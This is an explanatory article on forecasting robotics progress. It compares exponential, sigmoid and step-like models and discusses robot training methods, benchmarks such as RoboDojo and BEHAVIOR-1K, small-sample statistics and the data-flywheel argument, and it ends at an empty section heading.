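# Extrapolating progress in robotics: exponential, sigmoid and step-like models

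## How robots learn, and the pattern in dispute

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Robots improved slowly at walking and handling objects for decades, then began to improve quickly in the 2020s. Forecasters now try to estimate when robots might take over various kinds of physical work by fitting a curve to past progress and extending it. The estimate depends heavily on the type of curve, because an exponential (growth by a constant factor), a sigmoid (an S-shaped rise towards a ceiling) and a series of jumps can all fit much the same data and then diverge within a few years.

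### Locomotion and manipulation

Roboticists distinguish locomotion, moving the robot's own body (walking, running, climbing), from manipulation, using hands or grippers to move, reshape or assemble objects. Manipulation is harder, largely because of what the robot touches. A walking robot mainly touches the ground and, as the robot entrepreneur Brian Machado told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything". The floor stays in place and keeps its shape, so the robot's motion depends mostly on its own weight, joints and motors, which its builders can measure. A gripper moves or deforms the object it touches. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when lifted, and engineers struggle to write one model that covers them all.

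Small errors also matter more when a robot handles objects than when it moves around. The research group Epoch AI noted in a 2026 review of what robots can do that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Legged robots are a slight exception, since putting a foot down at the wrong height can topple the robot. Even so, rigid ground is far easier to describe to a computer than most of the things people want robots to pick up.

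Cloth is an extreme case. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, are enough to say where a box is, but a crumpled towel has no such short description because it can take countless shapes. It also hides much of its own surface from the camera. Matas, James and Davison (2018) note in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* that a single attempt to move cloth can change its shape a great deal. Yet people fold towels without thinking. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, describes the general mismatch as Moravec's paradox, in which engineers have found movement harder to build into machines than reasoning.

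### How a robot comes to fold a towel

Researchers have tried nearly every way of controlling a robot on towels and T-shirts, which makes folding a convenient way to compare the methods.

The oldest method is to write the robot's behaviour by hand. A programmer specifies what the robot should look for and do next, often using a physical model, meaning equations for how objects move or hang. Pieter Abbeel and his students at Berkeley got a human-sized robot to fold laundry this way. The University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) describes their first program, which compared pictures from two cameras, pixel by pixel, to work out the towel's shape and find a corner. Each comparison took two or three seconds, but the robot had to look from many angles, so it needed perhaps five minutes to find each corner. A later version used a model of how cloth hangs. It started with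 a list of every garment the robot might be holding and every point where the robot might be gripping it. The robot then grasped the cloth repeatedly, and the program ruled out possibilities that did not fit the camera image.

Programs like these run to thousands of lines. They could be reliable, but *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) reports that early systems took 10 to 20 minutes per garment. Matas and colleagues also note that cloth models are very sensitive to stiffness and friction, so a program that works on one towel may fail on another.

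Reinforcement learning uses a score, or reward, instead of instructions. The robot's control program, called a policy, tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earn a reward. This takes an enormous number of attempts, so researchers mostly do it in simulation. According to a 2026 overview in the Hindustan Times, a computer can run a vast number of simulated repetitions in seconds.

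Training a robot to fold a towel in simulation requires simulating cloth. Matas and colleagues found that in the best simulator available to them, the gripper either passed through the fabric or pushed it away. They faked the grasp by pinning the cloth to the fingers in software, and made the pin fail 5% of the time so that the policy would also train on failed grasps. They also had to define success (a reward of 100 for a finished fold, nothing otherwise) and supply 20 demonstrations, because random movements almost never fold a towel. They varied colours, lighting and camera positions at random, hoping that the real world would look like one more variation.

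After about a day of training, the policy folded a small towel diagonally in 90% of simulated attempts and folded a larger one up to a mark in 86%. On a real arm, with 30 trials of each task, it got within 5 cm of the target in 20% of the diagonal folds and 43% of the folds to the mark. The standard for success may have been looser in simulation, so comparing these rates does not give the exact drop in performance. But real cloth was much stiffer than simulated cloth, and the policy had never trained on cloth that stiff. Roboticists call the loss of performance between simulation and the real world the sim-to-real gap.

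Imitation learning needs neither a simulator nor a reward. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements, and the policy then learns to reproduce the recorded movements. This mainly requires human time. Understanding AI reports that the startup Physical Intelligence used 176 successful recordings, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. With towels, the choice of recordings also matters. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) recommends starting with three typical layouts (horizontal, vertical and slightly disordered) and gradually adding more varied ones, so that the policy learns to grasp reliably before it has to handle the varied layouts.

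*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a characteristic weakness of copying. The policy drifts slightly from what the demonstrators did, reaches a situation nobody recorded, makes a larger mistake there, and may never recover. One remedy is to let the robot try, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the training data. Without such help, results can be poor. In the robot benchmark *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an imitation policy called ACT folded a towel in 2 of 5 trials under familiar conditions and in 0 of 5 under changed ones. Five trials is very few, but the policy also did badly on most of the other tasks.

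Robot foundation models are meant to spare developers from starting from scratch for each task. Developers first train one large model on broad data (pretraining), then train it briefly on a specific task (fine-tuning). The most common kind is the vision-language-action model. *π0* (2024), for example, starts with a model that already handles images and text, adds an output that produces continuous robot movements, and trains the whole model on recordings of 68 tasks on 7 robot set-ups, plus a shared dataset from 22 robots. The resulting model followed spoken-style commands only at a rudimentary level, and it needed further training on carefully chosen examples to handle laundry. Other developers start with models that generate video, or with very large simulations.

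To fold towels, Su and colleagues, who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea, pretrained a model on about 5,000 hours of recordings from two-armed robots. They then added folding demonstrations and human corrections for several kinds of laundry at once. The finished model takes in three camera views, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of arm movements. Pretraining seems to help. In a small test in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with robot pretraining folded a towel in 5 of 10 trials, while a comparison model without it succeeded in 2. The comparison model often failed because its arms moved at different speeds and the towel slipped out. Broader evidence comes from Epoch AI, which reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

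The newest work partly returns to written programs, with an AI system as the programmer. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects software by itself. The agent built a rough simulation of the workspace, invented practice tasks, and wrote and repaired a library of robot routines. It then had five trials on the real robot, about 10 minutes in all. It used each trial to correct the simulation, then tested new repairs there. With no demonstrations, the robot then folded a towel in half in 8 of 10 attempts, while the best of four rival methods succeeded in 2. A person still had to reset the scene between the five trials.

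### Slow, then fast

In June 2015 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots organised after the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to the Defense Department's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks, using robots that carried their own power and had a badly degraded link to their operators. The robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IEEE Spectrum reported that much of its success came from wheels on its knees, which let it kneel and roll where others had to balance.

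Most of the humanoids at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, some of whom had competed, traces the failures to operator mistakes, software bugs and behaviours too brittle for small surprises. One team had trouble with a slightly longer drill bit, and another team's robot fell after its estimate of the ground was off by 4 cm. No robot used the stair railings or a wall for support, though this would have made balancing easier. Programmers avoided contacts because each new one made planning harder.

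At the 2025 Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, robots walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. At the same show in February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins, jumps and backflips. Sprint times at Beijing's robot games more than halved between 2025 and 2026.

This contrast makes today's robots look better than they are. A dance routine is rehearsed and performed on a known stage, while DARPA's course involved tools, doors and a task the teams had not seen. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs its routine beautifully until it meets an unexpected kerb. Atkeson and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that the field had produced many convincing videos but that most robots did badly once researchers no longer controlled the test.

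Folding allows a closer comparison. According to Avigal and colleagues, robots managed three to six folds an hour before 2022. Their two-armed system, which learned from 4,300 example actions, reached 30 to 40 folds an hour with a success rate of 93%. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a shirt-folding robot from DYNA Robotics managed roughly 40 an hour. The garments and conditions differ, but these figures suggest a large jump in speed followed by very little improvement. Over the same years, however, folding moved out of the laboratory and into commercial use. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. Progress can therefore look fast or stalled, depending partly on whether one plots commercial output or folding speed.

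### Three curves through one history

In an exponential model, a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal period. If it doubles each year, it might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. (All the series here are invented.) The early years look slow only because doubling a small number adds little, so an exponential trend would produce a long quiet stretch and then a rush even though the growth factor never changes.

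A sigmoid, or logistic, model starts almost like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the series might go 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. The first four values are hard to tell from an exponential. Yearly gains are largest around the middle, when people are also most tempted to extrapolate. A success rate must eventually flatten because it cannot pass 100%, but the number of robots at work and the length of the tasks they can finish have no such obvious limit.

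In a step-like model, progress alternates between plateaus and jumps, as in the series 3, 3, 3, 4, 20, 20, 21, 60. The jumps usually come when a new method arrives. The recent growth rate is a poor guide to future progress because it is near zero on a plateau and very high during a jump, and a forecaster can't use either figure to predict when somebody will invent the next method.

Optimists in the 2020s think progress in robotics is compounding. In their view, better robots attract more buyers, the additional robots in use collect more training data, and that data makes the next robots better still. The Hindustan Times overview suggests that robots will become "exponentially more capable" if recent advances in language models carry over to them, though it also lists serious obstacles to deployment. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble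 other robots like itself in less than two years.

Others think recent progress is the steep part of an S-curve. In their view, learned control has made some fairly easy gains possible, and progress will be much slower on the remaining problems, such as unfamiliar objects, jobs that take hours and rare failures. Understanding AI compares robotics with self-driving cars, which produced impressive demonstrations in the mid-2010s. A decade later Waymo, its main example, offered driverless taxis in only 11 cities. The comparison is about deployment more than skill, and Waymo did keep improving, so it is better evidence for a long period of slow progress than for a hard limit.

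The recent gains could also be one jump, or several close together. Lambert's timeline of Google's robot research lists reinforcement learning in 2018, a switch to imitation in early 2022 and a vision-language model in 2023, so much of the advance came with changes of method. Lambert expected "slow burns" in separate specialities, with a step change only if robots became common enough to supply data in bulk. If he was right about what would cause a step change, the pace since then is a poor guide to future progress unless we know whether the current methods still have room to improve.

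## How robot progress is measured

Fitting a curve to robot progress requires a quantity to plot. The most common choice is the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that a robot completes by a stated standard. The rate depends heavily on that standard, since "folded the towel" could mean neat quarters with the edges aligned, or just one corner within 5 cm of another. Many tests also give partial credit for the steps a robot finishes. For example, a robot making a sandwich earns some credit for opening the peanut butter, even if it then drops the knife and fails to make the sandwich.

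Researchers often express a robot's speed as a multiple of the time a person needs for the same task. Speed and success rate trade off. A robot allowed ten times as long as a person can retry a missed grasp, so a success rate means little without its time limit.

Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, and a good score in familiar conditions is weak evidence of it. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot models on a new benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with common rules. On some tasks, it tested each model in the standard scene and again after changing the background, lighting, objects and clutter. Two of the strongest models had partial-credit scores of 22.0 and 21.3 out of 100 in the standard scene, but only 1.6 and 7.0 in the altered scenes.

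Businesses care more about output and about how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. In a customer's account published by Physical Intelligence, the measures include success rate, items packed per hour and the strain on the staff who intervene remotely. These measures can improve at very different rates. Suppose a robot attempts 150 items an hour. If its success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the average time between failures goes from 27 seconds to 48 seconds. A rise from 95% to 99% takes it from 8 minutes to 40, and at 99.9% it is nearly seven hours. The later gains determine whether one person can look after many robots, even though they look much smaller than the early gain on a chart of success rates.

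### Simulated and physical tests

Simulated trials are easy to run once the simulator is built. Chen and colleagues gave most models 150 attempts at each simulated task, but only 10 at each task on real robots. Physical testing is slow because a person usually has to reset the scene after every attempt, and robots overheat or break. The newsletter Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. Chen and colleagues completed 180 in about 3.4 hours. They fixed the positions of the arms, cameras and lights, and overlaid a picture of the correct starting layout on the live camera view so that the person resetting the scene could match it.

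Building a good simulator takes a lot of work. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Understanding Robots, says a builder must get friction, mass and contact right, among other things, and that the work gets harder as the simulation grows.

It is not clear how well simulated results predict physical ones. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, which uses real robots. Agreement was weaker on RoboDojo, which tested ten models both in simulation and on real robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the successor to π0, came first in both, but InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The physical tasks differed from the simulated ones, so part of the disagreement may come from the tasks rather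 than from simulation.

Tasks can be harder in simulation than in reality. RoboDojo's best success rate was 8.8% in simulation and 12.8% on physical robots. Expert human operators controlling the same robots remotely achieved 76% in simulation and 100% in reality.

### Two benchmarks, 89% and 12%

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, includes two simulated benchmarks that give opposite impressions of robotics.

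The version of RLBench that the Index tracks has 18 short tasks, such as picking things up, stacking them and working simple mechanisms. Each method trains on 100 demonstrations per task. As of January 2026, the best average success rate was 89.4%, achieved by a method called EquAct, up from about 48% in 2022. The previous leader had reached 86.8%.

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, chosen from surveys that asked people what they wanted robots to help with. The robot must move around a simulated home and carry out long sequences of steps. In the 2025 challenge, the winning team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. Its partial-credit score, which measures the share of a task's subgoals that the robot achieves, was about 26%.

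The scoring rule also affects how close the BEHAVIOR-1K teams look. The second and third teams were nearly tied on full success, at 11.4% and 10.8%, but scored 25.1% and 15.9% on partial credit. Partial credit is more sensitive to progress on hard tasks, where nearly every attempt fails, but a partly finished chore may not be much use to a robot's owner.

Neither benchmark helps much in choosing between the exponential, sigmoid and step-like models. RLBench has several years of scores, but the best method has only about 10 points left to gain, so the curve will have to flatten soon even if robots keep improving as fast as ever. Some of the rise may also come from researchers aiming at the same 18 tasks for years, although Stanford HAI notes that EquAct outperformed earlier methods on a harder version with objects rotated in every direction too. BEHAVIOR-1K has plenty of room for improvement,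 but the Index gives only one year of scores for it.

### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

RoboDojo shows how much an overall score depends on what goes into it. Its 42 simulated tasks fall into five categories:

- Generalization (12 tasks) tests robots in both familiar and altered scenes.
- Precision (8 tasks) includes jobs such as pushing tubes into narrow holes.
- Long-horizon (8 tasks) requires a series of dependent steps, such as sorting several objects into the right places.
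- Memory (6 tasks) requires the robot to use something it can no longer see. In one task an object disappears along a conveyor belt and the robot must later pick out a matching one.
- Open (8 tasks) gives instructions that were not in the training data, although the skills they call for were.

Models train on 100 demonstrations of each task in the first four categories and none from the last. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so a memory task counts for more than a generalization task. The table gives success rates for the four models with the highest average scores in July 2026, and an extra column gives their averages without the memory category.

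| | Generalization | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open | Average | Average without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 0.6% | **8.8%** | 8.0% |
| Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 8.0% | **9.0%** |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| X-VLA | 6.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
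| Human operators | 87.8% | 64.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

A benchmark's ranking can change with its choice of tasks even when the models stay the same. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA leads overall because it is far ahead on memory. Without that category, Spatial Forcing would be first. X-VLA would lead a benchmark made up only of precision tasks.

The general AI model GPT-6 Astra also topped the simulated leaderboard for a while. Understanding Robots found that it did well on tasks needing general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on precise handling. It might not have led if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks. RoboDojo now lists the scores of such systems separately from those of specialised robot models.

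The choice of tasks matters just as much on real robots. π0.5 succeeded in 21.7% of attempts at the six tasks for one type of robot arm and 3.3% of attempts at the six tasks for another. Both the arms and the tasks differed, so it is unclear from these figures which caused the gap.

### Holson's everyday tasks

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 tasks that he thought would force robotics to advance. He explained that robots that learned from demonstrations generally had no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm. He looked for chores that, unlike folding towels, require the abilities these robots lacked, and offered real medals for them. An entry had to be an uncut video at normal speed, with the robot working autonomously and taking no more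 than ten times as long as Holson had.

The table shows which organisation had demonstrated each task by January 2026. "PI" is Physical Intelligence.

| | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (nobody) | Self-closing pull door (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang up a dress shirt (nobody) |
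| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Unlock a door with a key (PI, under easier rules) |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange by hand (nobody) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (PI) | Clean peanut butter off the gripper (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence announced its 10 completed tasks after about three and a half months. Some accounts say 11 because the robot also peeled an orange, but the company did not count that task because the robot used a tool. A stricter judge might count nine, because Holson wanted the key dropped into the robot's hand and used without help from the other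 hand, whereas Physical Intelligence's robot picked it up from a table and turned it round with both grippers.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives its robot's average success rate as 52% and average task progress as 72%. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. It also needed separate training for each task, though most required under nine hours of data. A comparison model without pretraining on robot data completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

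Holson said that a different table, different lighting or even a different sock might make the robot fail. So the result is strong evidence that a pretrained model can quickly learn a wide range of short chores, but much weaker evidence that the robot could work unsupervised in a kitchen. Hardware also limited which tasks the robot could try. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

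According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, the Chinese company Star Motion Era has since beaten Physical Intelligence's times on the key and sock tasks, and peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds. The article gives no success rates, so these could be the best runs of many.

In January 2026 Holson published a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. It also has 15 tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet, opening a granola bar, sorting a poker hand and getting into a car. More than seven months later, Understanding AI wrote that it knew of no announced solution to any of them. In August 2026, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* reported that humanoids at a competition in Beijing had struggled to hammer nails.

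Holson's choice of tasks accounts for much of the jump followed by a plateau that would appear if his two lists were plotted on one chart. He underestimated robots when he wrote the first list, then tried to make the second one harder. The lack of winners on the second list doesn't show that robots can't do the tasks, since it is unclear how many companies have tried. Physical Intelligence says its work on the first list was not a focused research project. A company with other priorities could leave a solvable task unclaimed for months.

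### What 20 trials can show

Robot tests are often small, so chance has a large effect on the results. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 70%, but its rate over thousands of attempts in the same conditions might be noticeably higher or lower. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent attempts. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way. The Wilson method, which handles small samples better, gives an interval of 48% to 85%.

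Comparing two results from a small number of trials is harder than interpreting one. If last year's robot succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and this year's succeeded in 14 of 20, the apparent gain is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 45.

A third year of results doesn't make a forecast much more precise. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8, 11 and 14 out of 20 attempts in three successive years, or 40%, 55% and 70%. The best-fitting straight line rises 15 points a year and reaches 90% after another 16 months. But the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.3 to 29.7 points a year. At the top of that range the robot would reach 90% in eight months, and at the bottom it would take more than 60 years.

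To tell an exponential from a sigmoid, a forecaster also needs to know whether the yearly gains are growing or shrinking. In this example both gains are 15 points, so the measured change between them is zero, with a margin of error of about 53 points. Data like these fit all three models from the last section.

More trials would narrow the margin of error, but the number needed rises quickly. At a success rate of 70%, a margin of 5 points either way requires about 320 attempts, which would take three days at Pantograph's pace for one model on one task. Averaging over many tasks is often more practical. When Chen and colleagues repeated their physical tests three times on three models, the standard deviation of the overall success rates was at most 1.3 points, but it reached 15 points on single tasks with 10 attempts each.

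The formula also leaves out some sources of error. It treats attempts as independent, but a camera that slips out of position can spoil every attempt for the rest of the afternoon. Even a precise score on 18 tasks may be a poor predictor of the robot's performance on another task.

### Why there is no long, consistent series

Forecasters can track language models with summary measures such as METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Understanding Robots argues that robotics has no similar measure, partly because robot developers are not all working on the same thing. The main language-model companies all train for coding and office-style tasks, so their models' scores tend to rise together. Robot companies often tune a machine for one job, and success at that job is weak evidence that the machine can do even closely related ones.

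The tests keep changing because researchers stop learning much from a benchmark once most models do well on it. They then build a harder one, and the scores drop. Benchmarks are also difficult to keep going. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, by someone who briefly ran a robotics competition, says organisers need money for robots or large simulations, and enough enthusiasm to attract entrants. The tasks have to be hard enough to be interesting, but not so hard that nobody seems to be making progress.

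Videos fill some of the gap, but companies choose which ones to publish. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has about a 97% chance of at least one success in five takes, and one that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance in ten takes. An uncut video shows that the robot can do the task, but gives almost no information about how often it succeeds. Speed is also hard to judge, because companies often speed up their videos. Holson found this so persistent that he dropped the normal-speed rule from his second list.

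Independent tests could settle such questions, but almost none exist for the leading American models. Understanding Robots notes that most of the American entries on leaderboards such as RoboDojo come from organisations with reasons to release their models openly, such as Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is the main exception. For the newest models from Generalist, Dyna and Skild, the public must rely mostly on the companies' own videos and blog posts.

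RoboDojo's rules may be part of the reason. A company can test a model privately without handing it over, but must release the trained model and code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. This makes results easier to check, but gives companies with valuable secret models a good reason to stay off the leaderboard.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model when a company releases it. In Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, a university group tested a version of π0 in its own workspace. The model folded a newspaper in a setting that was new to it, and the group was "largely impressed".

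Competitions and fixed lists of tasks are still useful. Holson wrote his first list, and his expectations for it, before anyone attempted the tasks, so Physical Intelligence could not choose tasks to suit its robot. The company progressed faster than he expected, and he cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. Competitions that repeat the same events also allow direct comparisons. *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the best standing high jump at Beijing's robot games rose from 0.95 m in 2025 to 2.88 m in 2026. One expert attributed the records mostly to mechanical optimisation for a single task, so they are better evidence about jumping than about robots in general.

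The United States may get more shared tests for robots. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans for a range of humanoid challenges at a conference in California on 6–9 December 2026, with the involvement of NIST, the federal standards agency.

An easier way to build a series is to run old models on new tests. Chen and colleagues did this by testing π0, from 2024, and π0.5, from 2025, on RoboDojo. Both models came out before RoboDojo existed, so Physical Intelligence could not have designed either around it, and both were then trained on the same RoboDojo demonstrations. Average success in simulation rose from 1.5% to 6.9%. On real robots, π0 succeeded in 3 of 180 attempts and π0.5 in 23, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Two models are too few to show the shape of a curve, but researchers could extend the series by running later models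 on the same tasks, provided that companies let outsiders test them.

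## The case for exponential growth

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects robots to improve much faster once they start doing useful work. In an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), he said he thinks less about when general-purpose robots will be finished than about "the date when the flywheel starts". He means a loop in which robots collect experience as they work and become good enough to do more work as a result. He hoped that within a year or two a robot would be doing a job people really wanted done. His median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself was five years.

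### The compounding loop

The argument has four steps:

1. A company pretrains a model on recordings of many tasks, places and types of robot.
2. The broader model needs less new data for each additional task, so teaching becomes cheaper.
3. Jobs that used to cost too much to teach become worth automating, and more robots go to work.
4. Those robots bring in revenue and recordings, including recordings of rare failures. The company uses both to build a broader model, and the loop starts again.

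This loop produces exponential growth only if each turn multiplies the useful data by roughly the same factor in roughly the same time. If each turn adds a fixed amount, the data grows linearly.

Levine also expects robots to learn more than their trainers demonstrate. He argues that once a model has seen enough varied behaviour, it begins to combine pieces of it in new ways. One of his company's laundry robots picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the spare one back in the bin. The researchers had not expected this, but the robot did it again whenever they dropped an extra item on the table. If skills combined freely, ten skills would give 90 ordered pairs and twenty would give 380, so a little more training could enable robots to do many more jobs. In RoboDojo's published tests, however, the leading models almost always failed when new instructions called for familiar skills.

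Patel asked why language models, already in wide use, had not learned every office job through a loop of this kind. Levine replied that developers do study the models in use and correct them, and that learning this way may be slightly easier for robots. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, and the robot can usually try again. People working beside a robot also have good reason to help it succeed, and their help can become training data.

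### Evidence for each link

The claim that broad pretraining makes robots easier to teach has the best support. Physical Intelligence needed only small amounts of data for most of Holson's tasks, and Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots even when developers supplied only 5.6 hours of data for the specific task.

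Generalist's later models seem to need even less training. According to Wallstreetcn's *GEN-1.5 Brings Important Progress* (2026), the number of training updates needed for a new task fell from hundreds to dozens or fewer. For actions lasting 3 to 12 seconds, GEN-1.5 can attempt the action with objects in new positions after one demonstration, without further training. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it could almost do already.

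Pooling data from different robots can help too. Levine told Heater, in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), that he and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their recordings, trained one model on all the data, and sent it to some of those laboratories for testing. Its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own systems, which had been tuned for a long time. Physical Intelligence has also found that broader pretraining makes recordings of people more useful for training robots, so a better model could learn from cheaper data.

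There is some evidence that companies deploy more robots when teaching them takes less work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets outside developers upload recordings, adapt the company's latest model and run it over the internet. The robot maker Almond got a two-armed robot to remove rough edges from metal parts after four days of work with the service. Another partner, Actor, has an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah. These early examples arrived roughly when Levine had hoped, but Epoch AI's 2026 review, by Rivière and Denain, found that companies had not commercially deployed robots for most industrial and household tasks.

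There is one fairly direct test of whether deploying robots leads to better models. Physical Intelligence worked with Weave, a startup whose robots do laundry for customers, and compared two versions of the same model, only one of which had Weave's recordings in its pretraining data. Including the recordings cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. So data from working robots can make them better at the same job. The full feedback loop also requires data from one customer's laundry to make it easier to teach robots in kitchens and warehouses.

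Hours of work are also a poor measure of useful data. Levine told Heater that a model may have little left to learn from a very repetitive task after a few hours. He prefers jobs that a robot can do fairly well but that keep producing new kinds of mistakes. A thousand robots packing identical boxes could therefore add much less to the loop than a few dozen cleaning different kitchens.

Most companies have yet to start the loop. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (2026) describes it as a goal and quotes Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics startup Skild, on the "chicken-and-egg problem" that robots must do useful work to collect good data but need a lot of data before they can do useful work. Companies get round this by paying people to operate robots remotely, wear sensor gloves or film themselves doing chores. Data can grow exponentially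 this way only as long as budgets keep rising. The financial half of the loop, in which earnings from working robots pay for the next model, is also mostly an expectation.

Computing power is less likely to slow the loop. The research agenda *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest manipulation models were trained with about 1% of the computing power used to train leading AI models in other fields. The agenda identifies data as the likely constraint, and lists as an open question whether a larger market share will produce data that leads to further progress. Nobody knows how much data is enough. When Patel suggested that Levine's vision might take 100 or 1,000 times more data than Levine's company had, Levine replied, "we don't know that".

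### From more data to fewer errors

A forecast of robot skill also needs a rule linking data to error. Researchers often use a power law, and a later section examines how well one fits manipulation:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^a

Here L is the model's error and D is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the constants Dc and a to their experiments, and a larger a means that error falls faster as data grows. Suppose a company starts with D0 hours of data and doubles it every T months. After t months it has D0 × 2^(t/T) hours, and putting that into the power law gives:

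L(t) = (Dc/D0)^a × 2^(−at/T)

The first part is the starting error, which stays fixed. The second part halves whenever at/T goes up by one, which takes T/a months. So if data grows exponentially, error falls exponentially, and its halving time is the data's doubling time divided by a.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that data doubles every 6 months and a is 0.3. Error then halves every 6/0.3 = 20 months, during which the data grows about tenfold. This steady halving depends on exponential growth in data. If the company collected the same number of hours every year, it would need nine more years after the first to have ten times as much data, and about 90 more for the next tenfold increase.

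The loss L usually measures how far the model's predicted movements are from a demonstrator's, and task failures need not fall at the same rate. If they did, and a robot started by failing half the time, its failure rate would halve every 20 months. Its success rate at those intervals would be 50%, 75%, 87.5% and then about 94%. Progress would appear to level off, even though the average number of attempts per failure would keep doubling, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16.

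Exponential progress can be slow. At this pace the robot would need about 15 years to reach a success rate of 99.9%, and about a billion times as much data as it started with. According to Wallstreetcn, Generalist had passed 500,000 hours of data by April 2026. A billion times that is more than everyone on Earth spends awake in ten years. Anyone who expects very reliable robots soon must therefore assume that a is larger, that methods will improve, or that robots will learn more from each hour of data.

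Falling error would also lengthen the jobs that robots can finish. If each step of a job has an independent 1% chance of failing, a robot has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job a robot can complete with the same reliability, so an exponential fall in error should produce exponential growth in job length.

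### METR's comparison across domains

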